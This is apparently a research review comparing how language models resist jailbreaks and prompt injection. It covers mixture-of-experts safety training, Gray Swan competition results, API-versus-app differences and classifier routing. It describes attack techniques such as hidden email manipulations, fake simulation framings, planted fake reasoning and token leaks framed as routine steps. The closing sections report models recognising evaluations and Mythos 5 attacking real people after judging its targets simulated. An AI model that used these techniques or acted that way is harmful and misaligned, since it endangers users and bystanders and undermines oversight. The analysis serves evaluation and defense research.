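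The number of experts might explain some of the variation. If a router spread its tokens evenly, each Mixtral expert would handle a quarter of them and each Qwen3 expert a sixteenth. An expert that handles a quarter of all tokens has less chance to specialise in anything, including refusal. This explanation is plausible, but the models also differ in developer, size and safety training, and none of these studies varied only the number of experts.

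### Safety training that repairs only the router

Ordinary safety training can leave flaws in a mixture-of-experts model that a standard test won't reveal. The training rewards the model for refusing harmful requests and adjusts the router and the experts together. The router may learn to send those requests to experts that already refuse, so the experts that produced the harmful answers get little correction. An unfamiliar attack could still reach those experts, even though the model looks safer.

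In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a model the usual safety training and then restored its original routing. Most of the safety gain disappeared, which suggests that it had come from the router.

Their alternative trains the two parts separately. It starts with pairs of prompts that make the same harmful request, one plain version that the model refuses and one jailbreak that works. For each expert it calculates

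$$\Delta_e=\Pr(\text{active}\mid\text{jailbreak})-\Pr(\text{active}\mid\text{plain request})$$

Experts with a high $\Delta_e$ are unusually active when a jailbreak succeeds. The method freezes the router and trains only those experts to refuse. It then freezes the experts and trains the router to send a jailbreak to the same experts as the plain request. The second stage also helps avoid wrongful refusals of harmless requests. In one test on OLMoE, leaving it out raised wrongful refusals on XSTest by 12 percentage points.

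Liang and colleagues tested this defense on OLMoE, Mixtral and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which have 64, 8 and 128 experts per layer respectively. It stopped nearly all single-message jailbreaks, and attack success stayed low even when the attacker knew about the defense. They used GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

Marbut and colleagues found that the experts a router favours for harmful prompts are a poor guide to where refusal can be suppressed. They picked experts differently from Liang and colleagues, which may explain why the two findings seem to conflict. Marbut and colleagues compared harmful prompts with harmless ones, which differ in topic as well as danger, while Liang and colleagues largely removed the effect of topic by comparing two versions of the same request. Liang and colleagues were also looking for the experts responsible for harmful answers, which may not be the ones responsible for refusals.

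This means a developer can't assume that a training recipe from a dense model has had the same effect on a sparse one, but it doesn't make sparse models less safe than dense ones.

### Has anyone matched a dense model with a sparse one?

*MoE-RBench* by Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) has the best-matched pair of models. It compares T5, a dense transformer, with Switch, a version of T5 that replaces some layers with 32 experts and uses one expert per token. Both models do the same amount of computation per token and were trained on the same data, but Switch has many more weights.

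The researchers trained Switch and T5 to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on examples that people had written to fool earlier models. Switch answered 50.4% correctly and T5 48.3%. Switch also led by a point on ordinary examples, so perhaps half of its advantage on the hard ones reflects general ability. The test sets were also fixed, and nobody searched for inputs that would fool Switch or T5 in particular.

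For harmful instructions, Chen and colleagues compared other sparse and dense pairs that were less closely matched. One sparse model came from Llama 2, while its dense partner was OpenLlama, a separate model. They gave every model the same instruction training, with safety examples removed, and found sparse and dense models about equally safe. Adding 500 examples of refusals improved safety more in the sparse models. All of these models are very small by current standards, and none had the safety training of a commercial chatbot.

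*PsychoSafe* (2026) tested a more recent pair from a single family, the dense Qwen3.5-27B and the sparse Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on SORRY-Bench, which rewrites harmful requests by, for example, adding persuasion or translating them into a cipher. The dense model complied with 25.4% of the rewritten requests and the sparse one with 26.9%. Under a different system prompt the order reversed, with the dense model complying with 19.0% and the sparse one with 17.7%. The models also differ in size, since the sparse one has more weights in total but uses only about 3 billion of them per token.

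The overall rates are so close that architecture probably makes little difference to the results of this kind of test. The models did differ on one type of rewriting, a simple letter-shifting cipher, where the sparse model complied with 12.9% of requests and the dense model with 4.7%. The sparse model's safety training may cover ciphers less well, or the model may just be better at reading them. Sending both models harmless requests in the same cipher would help to show which.

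## How do commercial language models rank against prompt injection, and what explains the order?

Outsiders cannot retrain Claude, GPT or Gemini with one part changed, so to compare them they have to attack the finished models and look for patterns in the results. The largest public comparisons of this kind for AI agents are two competitions run by the security company Gray Swan. Developers also publish their own test results.

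### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the more recent competition, whose results appeared in March 2026. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

Each of the 41 scenarios placed an agent partway through a task. The attacker could write text in one place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as an email, a code comment or an advert on a web page. In one scenario, a user asks about urgent emails, and the attacker uses a fake marketing email to try to make the agent mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and then wrote a final reply that gave no hint of it. A program checked the actions, and a language model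 scored the reply.

Attackers could read the conversation so far and knew which action they needed to cause. Real attackers usually lack this information. Dziemian and colleagues asked vendors to switch off any filters they normally add to their APIs, so the results apply to models rather than products.

The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of all attempts that succeeded. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5%, followed by the smaller Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. OpenAI's GPT-5 models also had low rates. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was at 4.8%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, at 8.5%. All these models have since had successors.

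To make the contest fair, the organisers hid the models' names behind random aliases, different for each participant, and listed the models alphabetically by alias. The first model on the list was selected by default, so the default was effectively random too. Participants therefore couldn't target a model because of its reputation. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and models with more attackers didn't clearly have higher ASRs.

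Similar numbers of attackers don't guarantee similar effort, however. Gemini 2.5 Pro received 19,600 attempts and Opus 4.5 received 12,000, and a few skilled participants strongly influenced the results. One participant produced 63 nearly identical attacks, all presenting the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel. Together, these attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If such a person happens to focus on one model, its ASR will rise. Successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models sped up between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because people had found a good strategy and were reusing it.

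The models also faced somewhat different tests. DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and Meta's SecAlign 70B can't read images, so they skipped the eight scenarios in which an agent operates a computer through screenshots. This could have helped or hurt them, because attacks succeeded more often in computer use (3.1%) than in coding (2.5%) but less often than in other tool use (4.8%). GPT-5.1 joined only for the last wave. The organisers turned off reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it answers, on ten models but left it on for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Haiku 4.5.

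### How the order changes with the measure

A buyer might care more about how many kinds of attack can work than how often attempts succeed. Participants broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario those models faced, so the two tie for last on this measure.

The requirement to hide the attack also affects the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those passed the check on its reply, which gives its 8.5% score. For Opus 4.5, only 24% of harmful actions passed the reply check, which implies that it carried out the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. Gemini's rate is therefore about seventeen times Opus's on the published measure, but about eight times on harmful actions alone. By the same arithmetic, Haiku 4.5 acted harmfully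 in about 3% of attempts, so much of Opus's lead over Haiku came from its replies being more likely to reveal the attack. That helps if the user reads the reply in time, but it doesn't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

Dziemian and colleagues then collected 2,679 successful attacks, taking up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, and replayed them against every model. Alibaba's Qwen3 VL did worst, with 53% of the attacks succeeding, followed by Amazon's Nova 1 Premier at 51%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been last by a wide margin in the live competition, was at 45%. One likely reason for the change is that the replay included at most nine attacks on Gemini from each scenario. In the live competition, participants could have added hundreds of successes to the score by slightly varying one attack in a single scenario, because only exact repeats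 were excluded.

Opus 4.5 was still the most robust in the replay, at 2.5%. It also ranked first in another Gray Swan benchmark that used particularly strong attacks, although the results there were much less reassuring. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives its ASR as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100, while rates for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 reached 92%. For this generation, then, the top of the ranking was fairly stable but the order at the bottom changed.

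### Why attacks on strong models transfer further

In the replay, the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models, but only 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack which overcomes strong safety training exploits a more fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions. This may be right, but some asymmetry is unavoidable. Suppose testers try the same attacks on a strong model $S$ and a weak model $W$. Let $\Pr(W\mid S)$ be the share of the attacks that beat $S$ that also beat $W$. Then

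$$\frac{\Pr(W\mid S)}{\Pr(S\mid W)}=\frac{\Pr(W)}{\Pr(S)}$$

If 200 of 1,000 attacks beat the weak model, 10 beat the strong one and 8 beat both, then 80% of the attacks that beat the strong model also beat the weak one, but only 4% of those that beat the weak model also beat the strong one. The first percentage is 20 times the second because 200 is 20 times 10, whatever the attacks exploit. The Arena's participants chose different attacks for different models, so the two ratios match only approximately there, but the same effect must account for some of the pattern.

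Against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which Dziemian and colleagues added for the replay, 16% of all the attacks succeeded, compared with at least 44% of those that had beaten Opus 4.5. Beating a strong model is evidently a good sign that an attack will work on other models. The true figures may be higher, because attacks often fail when repeated even on the model they first beat.

The source of an attack collection can therefore bias a ranking. A test made only from attacks on Qwen3 VL would put Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 nearly level, at 0% and 1%. A test made only from attacks on Opus would be far harder for every model. Gray Swan has published 95 of the attacks, all of which beat Qwen3 VL and failed against every closed model. This selection is sensible for security, but it would make the closed models look almost perfectly robust in any comparison with Qwen that used the public set.

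A model's ASR can also be higher because the collection includes attacks that originally beat it. In the replay, about 67 of the 2,679 attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5. At least half of the 44 that had originally beaten it seem to have worked again, so they account for a third or more of its failures despite being fewer than 2% of the collection. Without those 44 attacks, its ASR would have been 1.7% or less.

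### Why the 2025 competition reported 100%

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a larger Gray Swan competition held a year earlier, in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and caused over 62,000 policy violations. They broke every model on every type of harmful behaviour in the contest, a success rate of 100%. The 2026 rates of 0.5% to 8.5% are far lower mostly because the two sets of figures count different things.

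| Successes counted | 2025 competition | 2026 Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Per attempt | About 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Per session (2025) or per attack submitted for judging (2026) | 12.7% | 12.8% |
| Behaviours or scenarios broken at least once | 100% for every model | From 35% for Opus 4.5 to 100% |

The first two rows agree so closely partly by luck, since sessions and submissions are different units and the two contests may have counted attempts somewhat differently. Still, a typical attempt was not obviously less likely to succeed in 2026.

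The last row does show a difference. Some of it comes from the number of attempts, which was around 1,900 for each combination of model and behaviour in the 2025 contest but about 320 per scenario for Opus 4.5. With six times as many attempts, participants would probably have broken Opus 4.5 in more than 13 scenarios. But its failures were also concentrated in certain scenarios. If every scenario had been equally easy to attack, a 0.5% chance of success per attempt would have broken it in about 80% of them.

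The contests also had different rules. In 2025, participants could attack as the user or through planted text, continue over several messages, and try to obtain forbidden information such as malicious code. They didn't need to hide what they had done. Planted instructions had an ASR of 27.1% per session, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. The other contest allowed only planted instructions, so it might have been expected to produce more successes, but it didn't. This may be because the models were better, participants had to conceal their attacks, or they could send only one message. The published results can't separate these explanations.

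The 2025 organisers also built a benchmark from 4,700 of the best attacks. A single attack broke the models on 20% to 60% of behaviours, and ten were enough to reach nearly 100% on most models, including some that hadn't been in the contest. These rates apply to an attacker who starts with a library of proven attacks.

### Rankings since the Arena

Gray Swan still runs competitions and updates its benchmark. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, gives results on 1,804 attacks from the first two quarters of the year, all chosen because they transferred well between models. After 15 attempts, the ASR was 1.0% for Fable 5.1, 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 6.5% for Claude Fable 5. The best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an ASR of 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

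This version leaves out models whose own attacks are in the collection, to avoid bias against them. It also lets every model reason before answering. But every ranked model now faces only attacks developed against other models, so the figures probably understate how often an attacker working directly on Fable 5.1 could succeed. The test setups also differ. Gray Swan ran the Claude models with Anthropic's general blocking classifiers but without its protections against prompt injection. It tested the other models through their public interfaces, which may include safeguards.

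Gray Swan gives each developer the attacks on its own models, which the developer could use in training. Later models from participating companies may therefore be better prepared for this style of attack than those from other companies. Anthropic proposed the Arena and helped design it, though other developers and two government institutes also advised on it. The hidden names and automatic checks left little room for favouritism in the scoring.

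Anthropic also tests its models against Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns to write better injections. The table shows attack success rates per attempt for four models, with reasoning on and Anthropic's injection protections off. The first column repeats the benchmark results after 15 attempts.

| Model | Benchmark, 15 attempts | Coding, older Shade | Coding, newer Shade | Computer use, Shade | Browser |
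|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.3% | 56.9% | 0.07% | 2.6% |
| Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.7% | 86.9% | 2.5% | 6.0% |
| Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 90.9% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Sonnet 5 | – | 0.3% | 19.5% | 2.3% | 0.3% |

Fable 5.1 does better than Opus 5 on the benchmark and against the newer version of Shade, but much worse against the older version. Routing explains much of this. In the older coding test, Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier sent 95% of Fable 5.1's requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks were on responses from that model. Fable 5.1's score on that test therefore almost entirely reflects Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 had no such fallback.

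Against the newer Shade, none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This is encouraging, but those requests weren't a random sample, because the classifier had already removed the ones that looked most like hacking, which may have included many of the best attacks.

The ranking probably also depends on which models the attacks were developed against. Gray Swan trained the older Shade on the same 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the new ones. Anthropic's browser attacks began as attacks on Claude Opus 4.7. The next model in that line, Opus 4.8, was answering in 20 of the 29 cases where a browser attack on "Fable 5.1" succeeded.

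### Comparing developers' own figures

Anthropic's reports break injection results down by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. A single average could obscure large differences between these conditions. According to VentureBeat's February 2026 coverage of the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, none of 200 attempts succeeded in one coding environment. When the agent operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and after 200 attempts the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

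OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6, added to its system card in August 2026, come from different tests. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the Sol version failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by OpenAI's automated attacker. For indirect attacks, the average attack success rates were 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

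Sol's 3.77% can't be soundly compared with Fable 5.1's figures, because the attackers and the tasks differ. Fable's figure is 0.1% for a single attempt on the Gray Swan benchmark and 56.9% on the newer Shade, so Sol looks dozens of times worse or 15 times better depending on which one is used.

Developers run different tests and publish different kinds of documents, as VentureBeat's comparison of spring 2026 models shows. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 with Gray Swan's benchmark, Shade and 129 browser environments of its own, while OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 with an internal test of connectors (links between the model and outside services). Google published a model card and a separate safety report for Gemini 3. Meta released open models with a set of security tools, but no card for a closed model.

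New models also come out faster than independent tests of them. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in its system card, though it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November, with a section on injection in its system card (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). The September ranking therefore covers the previous version of Fable.

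### Does the developer matter more than capability?

Claude models were the most robust group in both competitions and in the September 2026 benchmark. This is the most consistent pattern in the rankings, lasting about 18 months despite changes in the models, scenarios and ways of counting. In the 2025 competition, models from the same developer also tended to share weaknesses, so an attack that worked on one Claude or GPT model often worked on others in the same family.

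More capable models were not reliably more robust. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's ASR with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so models with higher scores tended to have slightly lower ASRs, but it was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.3). With only 13 models, a standard calculation gives a plausible range from about −0.74 to +0.29, which doesn't rule out a strong relationship.

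Comparisons between individual models are more persuasive. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Some of that gap comes from the computer-use scenarios, which excluded Kimi and had a 16.2% attack success rate against Gemini, but Gemini would have ranked last without them. Among Claude 4.5 models, the more capable ones were more robust. In the next generation, Sonnet 5 was more robust than the more capable Opus 5 in the coding and browser tests but less robust in computer use.

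Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its capability. The evidence for family is good, but the evidence for training is indirect. Models in a family share a developer, data, safety training, testing and probably much of the network's design, and none of the rankings varies these factors separately.

Two cases suggest that training can matter but isn't simple to get right. In the replay, Gemini 3 Pro was far more robust than Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an ASR of 16% compared with 45%. The collection included attacks that had already worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they can't explain a gap this large. Even if there had been the maximum of 369 such attacks and all of them had worked again, the remaining attacks would still have succeeded against it 36% of the time. Google evidently improved something between the two models. Meta built SecAlign 70B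 specifically to resist prompt injection, but it was one of the open-weight models, which generally did worse than the Claude and GPT models. Its training may have helped a weak starting model, or it may not have covered the kinds of attack that participants invented.

Some models may also rank higher because their safety training resembled the test. Coding had the lowest ASR of the three settings, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest this may be because the coding scenarios, which they adapted from real transcripts, resemble models' safety training data more closely. A model trained on similar scenarios would then do well in the Arena without being equally robust elsewhere.

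### Does reasoning make a model harder to hijack?

Reasoning could help a model detect that an instruction in an email didn't come from its user, but attackers can also imitate it. The most successful strategy in the Arena, with an ASR of 4.3%, was to plant fake reasoning that made the model seem to have already decided to act. Since most models had reasoning turned off, it is unclear whether this strategy would have worked as well on models with it turned on.

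Reasoning can't explain the main result of the Arena, because Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with it on and Opus 4.5 came first with it off. It could still have changed the order of models with similar scores. In the replay, 30% of attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without. The improvement may be larger than it looks, because the attacks in the collection had come from the reasoning version, which should have put that version at a disadvantage. But Moonshot released the two versions as separate models, so the extra training could be responsible for the difference.

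Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off is a better test of whether reasoning helps. In the 2025 competition, turning reasoning on made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust, while longer reasoning barely changed the robustness of OpenAI's o3-mini. Anthropic's 2026 tests with Shade found larger but inconsistent effects.

| Test | Opus 5, reasoning on | Opus 5, off | Sonnet 5, reasoning on | Sonnet 5, off |
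|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older Shade | 2.7% | 3.6% | 0.30% | 0.15% |
| Coding, newer Shade | 90.9% | 84.9% | 19.5% | 40.3% |
| Computer use | 0.2% | 3.6% | 2.3% | 4.9% |

Reasoning lowered the attack success rate (ASR) in four of the six comparisons. In coding, Sonnet 5's results are easier to interpret than Opus 5's, because Opus 4.8 answered more than half of Opus 5's requests in the older test. Against the newer Shade, reasoning halved Sonnet 5's ASR, lowering it by 21 percentage points. In computer use, all the successful attacks on Opus 5 without reasoning came from four of the 14 scenarios, so the apparent twentyfold improvement is based on very few scenarios.

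These comparisons were wrong at first. Gray Swan discovered that the Claude 5 runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had used reasoning because a default API setting had changed, so those cards were comparing reasoning with reasoning. The September figures correct the mistake, but it shows that a hidden setting can easily distort a comparison, even one published by the model's developer.

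### Why the rankings can't identify the best network type

Researchers can't test whether network architecture explains the order, because they don't know the architecture of most of the leading models. *Behold Mythos!*, a summary of the June 2026 release of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, lists their architecture, parameter count, training data and training methods as undisclosed. A commercial model might be dense or sparse, or mix attention with some other mechanism, and its developer can change the design between versions without telling anyone.

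Comparing the open models in the Arena doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 VL are mixtures of experts, and SecAlign 70B is a dense transformer. But each comes from a different company, and SecAlign is the only one trained mainly to resist injection. Any difference between it and the others could come from the architecture, the injection training or something else about the companies' methods.

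Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks which work across many models point to "fundamental weaknesses in instruction following architectures". The models do share a weakness, and it may well arise because language models process instructions and data as a single stream of text, but similar training could also produce it. Testing the architectural explanation would require a comparison with models that process text in a fundamentally different way, and none of the 13 is publicly known to be a state-space or diffusion model.

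## Does a result measured through an API hold for the consumer product?

Most published tests send requests to a language model through an API, while most people use an app. These are different access surfaces (routes by which a request reaches a model), and a vendor can put a different wrapper around the model on each. Results often change between the two, and so far nobody can predict in which direction.

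### Ordinary performance

Wang and colleagues compared the websites and APIs of seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems. They measured ordinary performance rather than resistance to attack, using nine benchmarks that covered science, maths, common sense, factual knowledge, social bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A program opened a new chat for each question, waited until every session was ready, then sent the question to all of them within seconds. If a vendor updated a model during the study, the update would therefore probably affect both the website and API results.

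Overall, all seven systems scored lower on the website than through the API, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. For GPT 5.4, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 through the API. The gap varied much more on individual tests. On WinoGrande, which asks which of two words fits a blank in a sentence, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% on the website. On the social bias test, GPT 5.3 Instant did 2.5 points better on the website.

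System rankings through the API only partly matched those on the website, with an average correlation of 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation was 0.96 on a factual test where scores ran from about 12% to 63%, but only 0.11 on a test where every system scored between about 92% and 96%. Small gaps between systems are easily reversed. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Haiku 4.5 by five points on WinoGrande through the API but finished slightly behind it on the website.

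The website's hidden system prompt is an obvious possible cause of the gap between API and website results. Versions of these prompts circulate publicly, so Wang and colleagues added them to the API requests for five of the systems. The average gap, ignoring its direction, fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. Four of the 45 combinations of system and benchmark help explain why it barely changed.

| System and test | API | API with copied prompt | Website |
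|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Thinking, sycophancy | 84.8% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast, sycophancy | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, sycophancy | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking, WinoGrande | 94.0% | 92.6% | 75.0% |

Adding the copied prompt brought the API score close to the website's in the first row and past it in the second, moved it further away in the third and barely changed it in the fourth. The copied prompts may have been incomplete or out of date. Even a perfect copy would not reproduce other differences between a website and an API, such as how the vendor serves the model.

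Changing the sampling settings had no significant effect on accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning mattered in only one of eight tests. But Wang and colleagues tested these changes on only two benchmarks, where the gaps between the API and the website were already small. Their WinoGrande results allow a rough check on reasoning. GPT 5.4 with reasoning switched off scored 85.4% through the API, still ten points above the website's score for the reasoning version. If the website skipped reasoning, that could therefore explain at most about half of the gap on WinoGrande.

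Claude Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to plainly harmful requests more often on the website than through the API, so chat products' lower scores on puzzles don't show that they are easier to attack. Repeated answers to the same question agreed 94.8% of the time on the websites and 96.9% through the APIs. If refusals vary in the same way, retrying would help an attacker slightly more on a website.

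### Protective responses by text and voice

Safety behaviour can also depend on how a person reaches the model. *Not the Same Protector* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok through an API, a text chat and a voice app. Every test used the same fictional account of about 120 words, in which a distressed speaker has been hurt in a fight. The researchers collected 30 responses for each combination of model and interface, 360 in all. Two of them coded every response for five kinds of protective behaviour, and a third checked a sample. The table gives the number of responses, out of 30, that told the user to get medical care or asked whether the user was safe or hurt.

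| Model | Medical care: API | Text | Voice | Safety question: API | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 30 | 30 | 25 | 0 | 23 | 22 |
| Gemini | 30 | 30 | 25 | 0 | 28 | 8 |
| GPT | 30 | 30 | 21 | 0 | 4 | 15 |
| Grok | 30 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Every model gave medical advice less often by voice. A fall from 30 to 25 is at the edge of what chance could produce, but the falls for GPT and Grok are much too large to be due to chance.

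Spoken replies are usually shorter, which might leave less room for medical advice. Lee and colleagues argue that length isn't the explanation, because GPT's voice and text replies had nearly the same median length (113 and 118 words) and the advice was still rarer in voice. But the voice replies without medical advice had a median of only 26 words, compared with 140 for those with it, which weakens the argument because a few very short replies may account for most of the omissions.

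The absence of safety questions in the API tests may not be due to API access, because the inputs and most of the models also differed. The Gemini, GPT and Grok models behind the APIs were different from those in the apps. Claude Sonnet 5 was the named model throughout, but its API didn't accept audio, so the researchers sent a transcript with measurements of pitch, pauses and speaking speed. The other APIs received recordings, so no API received the plain text that the researchers typed into the chats. The comparison between text and voice apps is cleaner, but it uses a single story and involves no attempt to attack the model.

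### A planted instruction that worked only through the API

Rahman and Kim (2026) provide the direct security evidence in *The Framing Gap*. They gave GPT-4o a fake access token through OpenAI's API, told it to keep the token confidential and asked it to summarise a web page containing planted instructions. Ten kinds of openly worded attack never worked. When the page presented the same leak as a routine technical step, two versions worked in all 20 trials each. A third, which made the attacker's address resemble a trusted one, worked in 14 of 20. A trial counted as a success only if the model also kept the token safe when it read a clean page.

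Rahman and Kim then opened their own ChatGPT account, mentioned a fake secret in the conversation and asked for summaries of pages carrying these three attacks and a fourth about account recovery. ChatGPT leaked the secret in none of the 48 valid trials. With no successes in $n$ trials, the upper end of the 95% interval they used is

$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2}=\frac{3.84}{48+3.84}\approx 7.4\%$$

where $z$ is 1.96. The interval therefore runs from 0 to 7.4%.

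That range assumes 48 independent trials, but the researchers repeated only four attacks. When Rahman and Kim rewrote one of the successful attacks in five ways, its success rate against GPT-4o ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the wording. If the four attacks in the product test count as only four trials, the same formula gives an upper limit of 49%. The test is good evidence that ChatGPT resisted these pages, but much weaker evidence that it would resist other pages an attacker might write.

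Rahman and Kim list five possible explanations that they couldn't tell apart. The simplest is that ChatGPT was running a different model. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and by spring 2026 Wang and colleagues were testing GPT 5.3 and 5.4 in ChatGPT. Rahman and Kim write that whatever stopped the leak must lie above the base model, but that doesn't follow if ChatGPT's base model was different.

ChatGPT's browsing tool may instead have removed suspicious text before the model read it. This seems unlikely for the account-recovery page, because ChatGPT commented on the planted request when it refused, so at least some of the text must have reached the model. A separate classifier may have recognised the injection. Rahman and Kim interpret the refusal as a sign of one, but a model could write the same refusal without a classifier.

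A stricter system prompt is also a plausible explanation, since one broadly worded instruction stopped GPT-4o's leaks in the paper's comparison of defences. The remaining explanation is that the secret could leak in fewer ways in ChatGPT. Through the API, the agent had a simulated tool for sending data to outside addresses, and sending the token with it counted as a leak. In ChatGPT, the researchers connected no such tool and counted only secrets that appeared in the reply, where they may be easiest to filter.

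This last difference means the two tests defined success differently. An agent connected to email or company files could still be vulnerable, so an enterprise buyer shouldn't treat the zero as a result for that kind of product.

### Which model answered?

A product can also change models partway through a test. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, classifiers passed certain requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. These requests involved cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Anthropic said that users would see a notice and that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

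The share is likely to be much higher in an attack test, because many attacks ask for exactly what the classifiers look for. If the product passes on a share $r$ of the attacks, its ASR is

$$A=(1-r)\,A_{\text{Fable}}+r\,A_{\text{Opus}}$$

where each rate on the right covers only the attacks that reach that model. In the older Shade coding test on Fable 5.1, $r$ was 95%.

The API handles the same requests differently from the apps. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that model switching is on by default in the apps, but API customers must set it up themselves. If they haven't, the request stops, and the API returns the usual success code with a reason for stopping.

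Suppose a tester sends 100 attacks to Fable 5 and the classifiers flag 40. Three of the other 60 succeed against Fable, and ten of the flagged ones would succeed against Opus. The app switches flagged requests to Opus, so its attack success rate (ASR) is 13%. Through an API without switching, the same attacks give an ASR of 3% if the tester counts stopped requests as failed attacks, or 5% if the testing program discards them as errors.

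After a switch, the app stays on Opus unless the user changes back, so one flagged message in a long conversation can change which model receives every later message. The checks also cover web results, files and other material the model reads, so a poisoned web page could trigger a switch even if the user's request is harmless.

Some routing and safeguards are invisible to users. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 also weakened its answers to some requests about advanced AI development without telling the user. Fortune also reported that Anthropic was becoming more open about this safeguard after a backlash from researchers, and Anthropic's help page now lists such requests among those that visibly switch models. The safeguard limited capability rather than attacks, but outsiders who hadn't read about it in the system card could easily have mistaken its effects for a weakness of the model.

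Updates can also change the routing. Fable 5 originally sent biology requests to Opus 4.8, but Anthropic later redirected them to Opus 5. According to Anthropic's help page, one update to the biology classifier took effect on the company's own apps and developer platform on 6 August 2026, and versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft were to get it later. Customers using the same model through different suppliers could therefore have had different safeguards for a time.

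A changed score doesn't prove there was an update, however. Rahman and Kim ran the same set of attacks on the same GPT-4o configuration twice and recorded 64 leaks in 160 trials in one run and 51 in the other, a difference of eight percentage points with no known change to the model. Wang and colleagues looked for hidden routing by comparing three accounts for each of four chat systems, and found no significant differences in accuracy. The three ChatGPT accounts scored between 90.7% and 93.9% on the bias test. These results make large differences between the accounts tested unlikely, but they can't rule out routing that affects only some requests.

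### When the model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

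A model that suspects it is being tested can behave worse if it concludes that nothing around it is real. During an AISI hacking test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people, so mistaking reality for a test can't be the whole explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in other companies' models, though it was most prominent in Mythos 5.

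Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Better training would reassure users, but if the newer models were just better at recognising a test, the improvement might not carry over to ordinary use.

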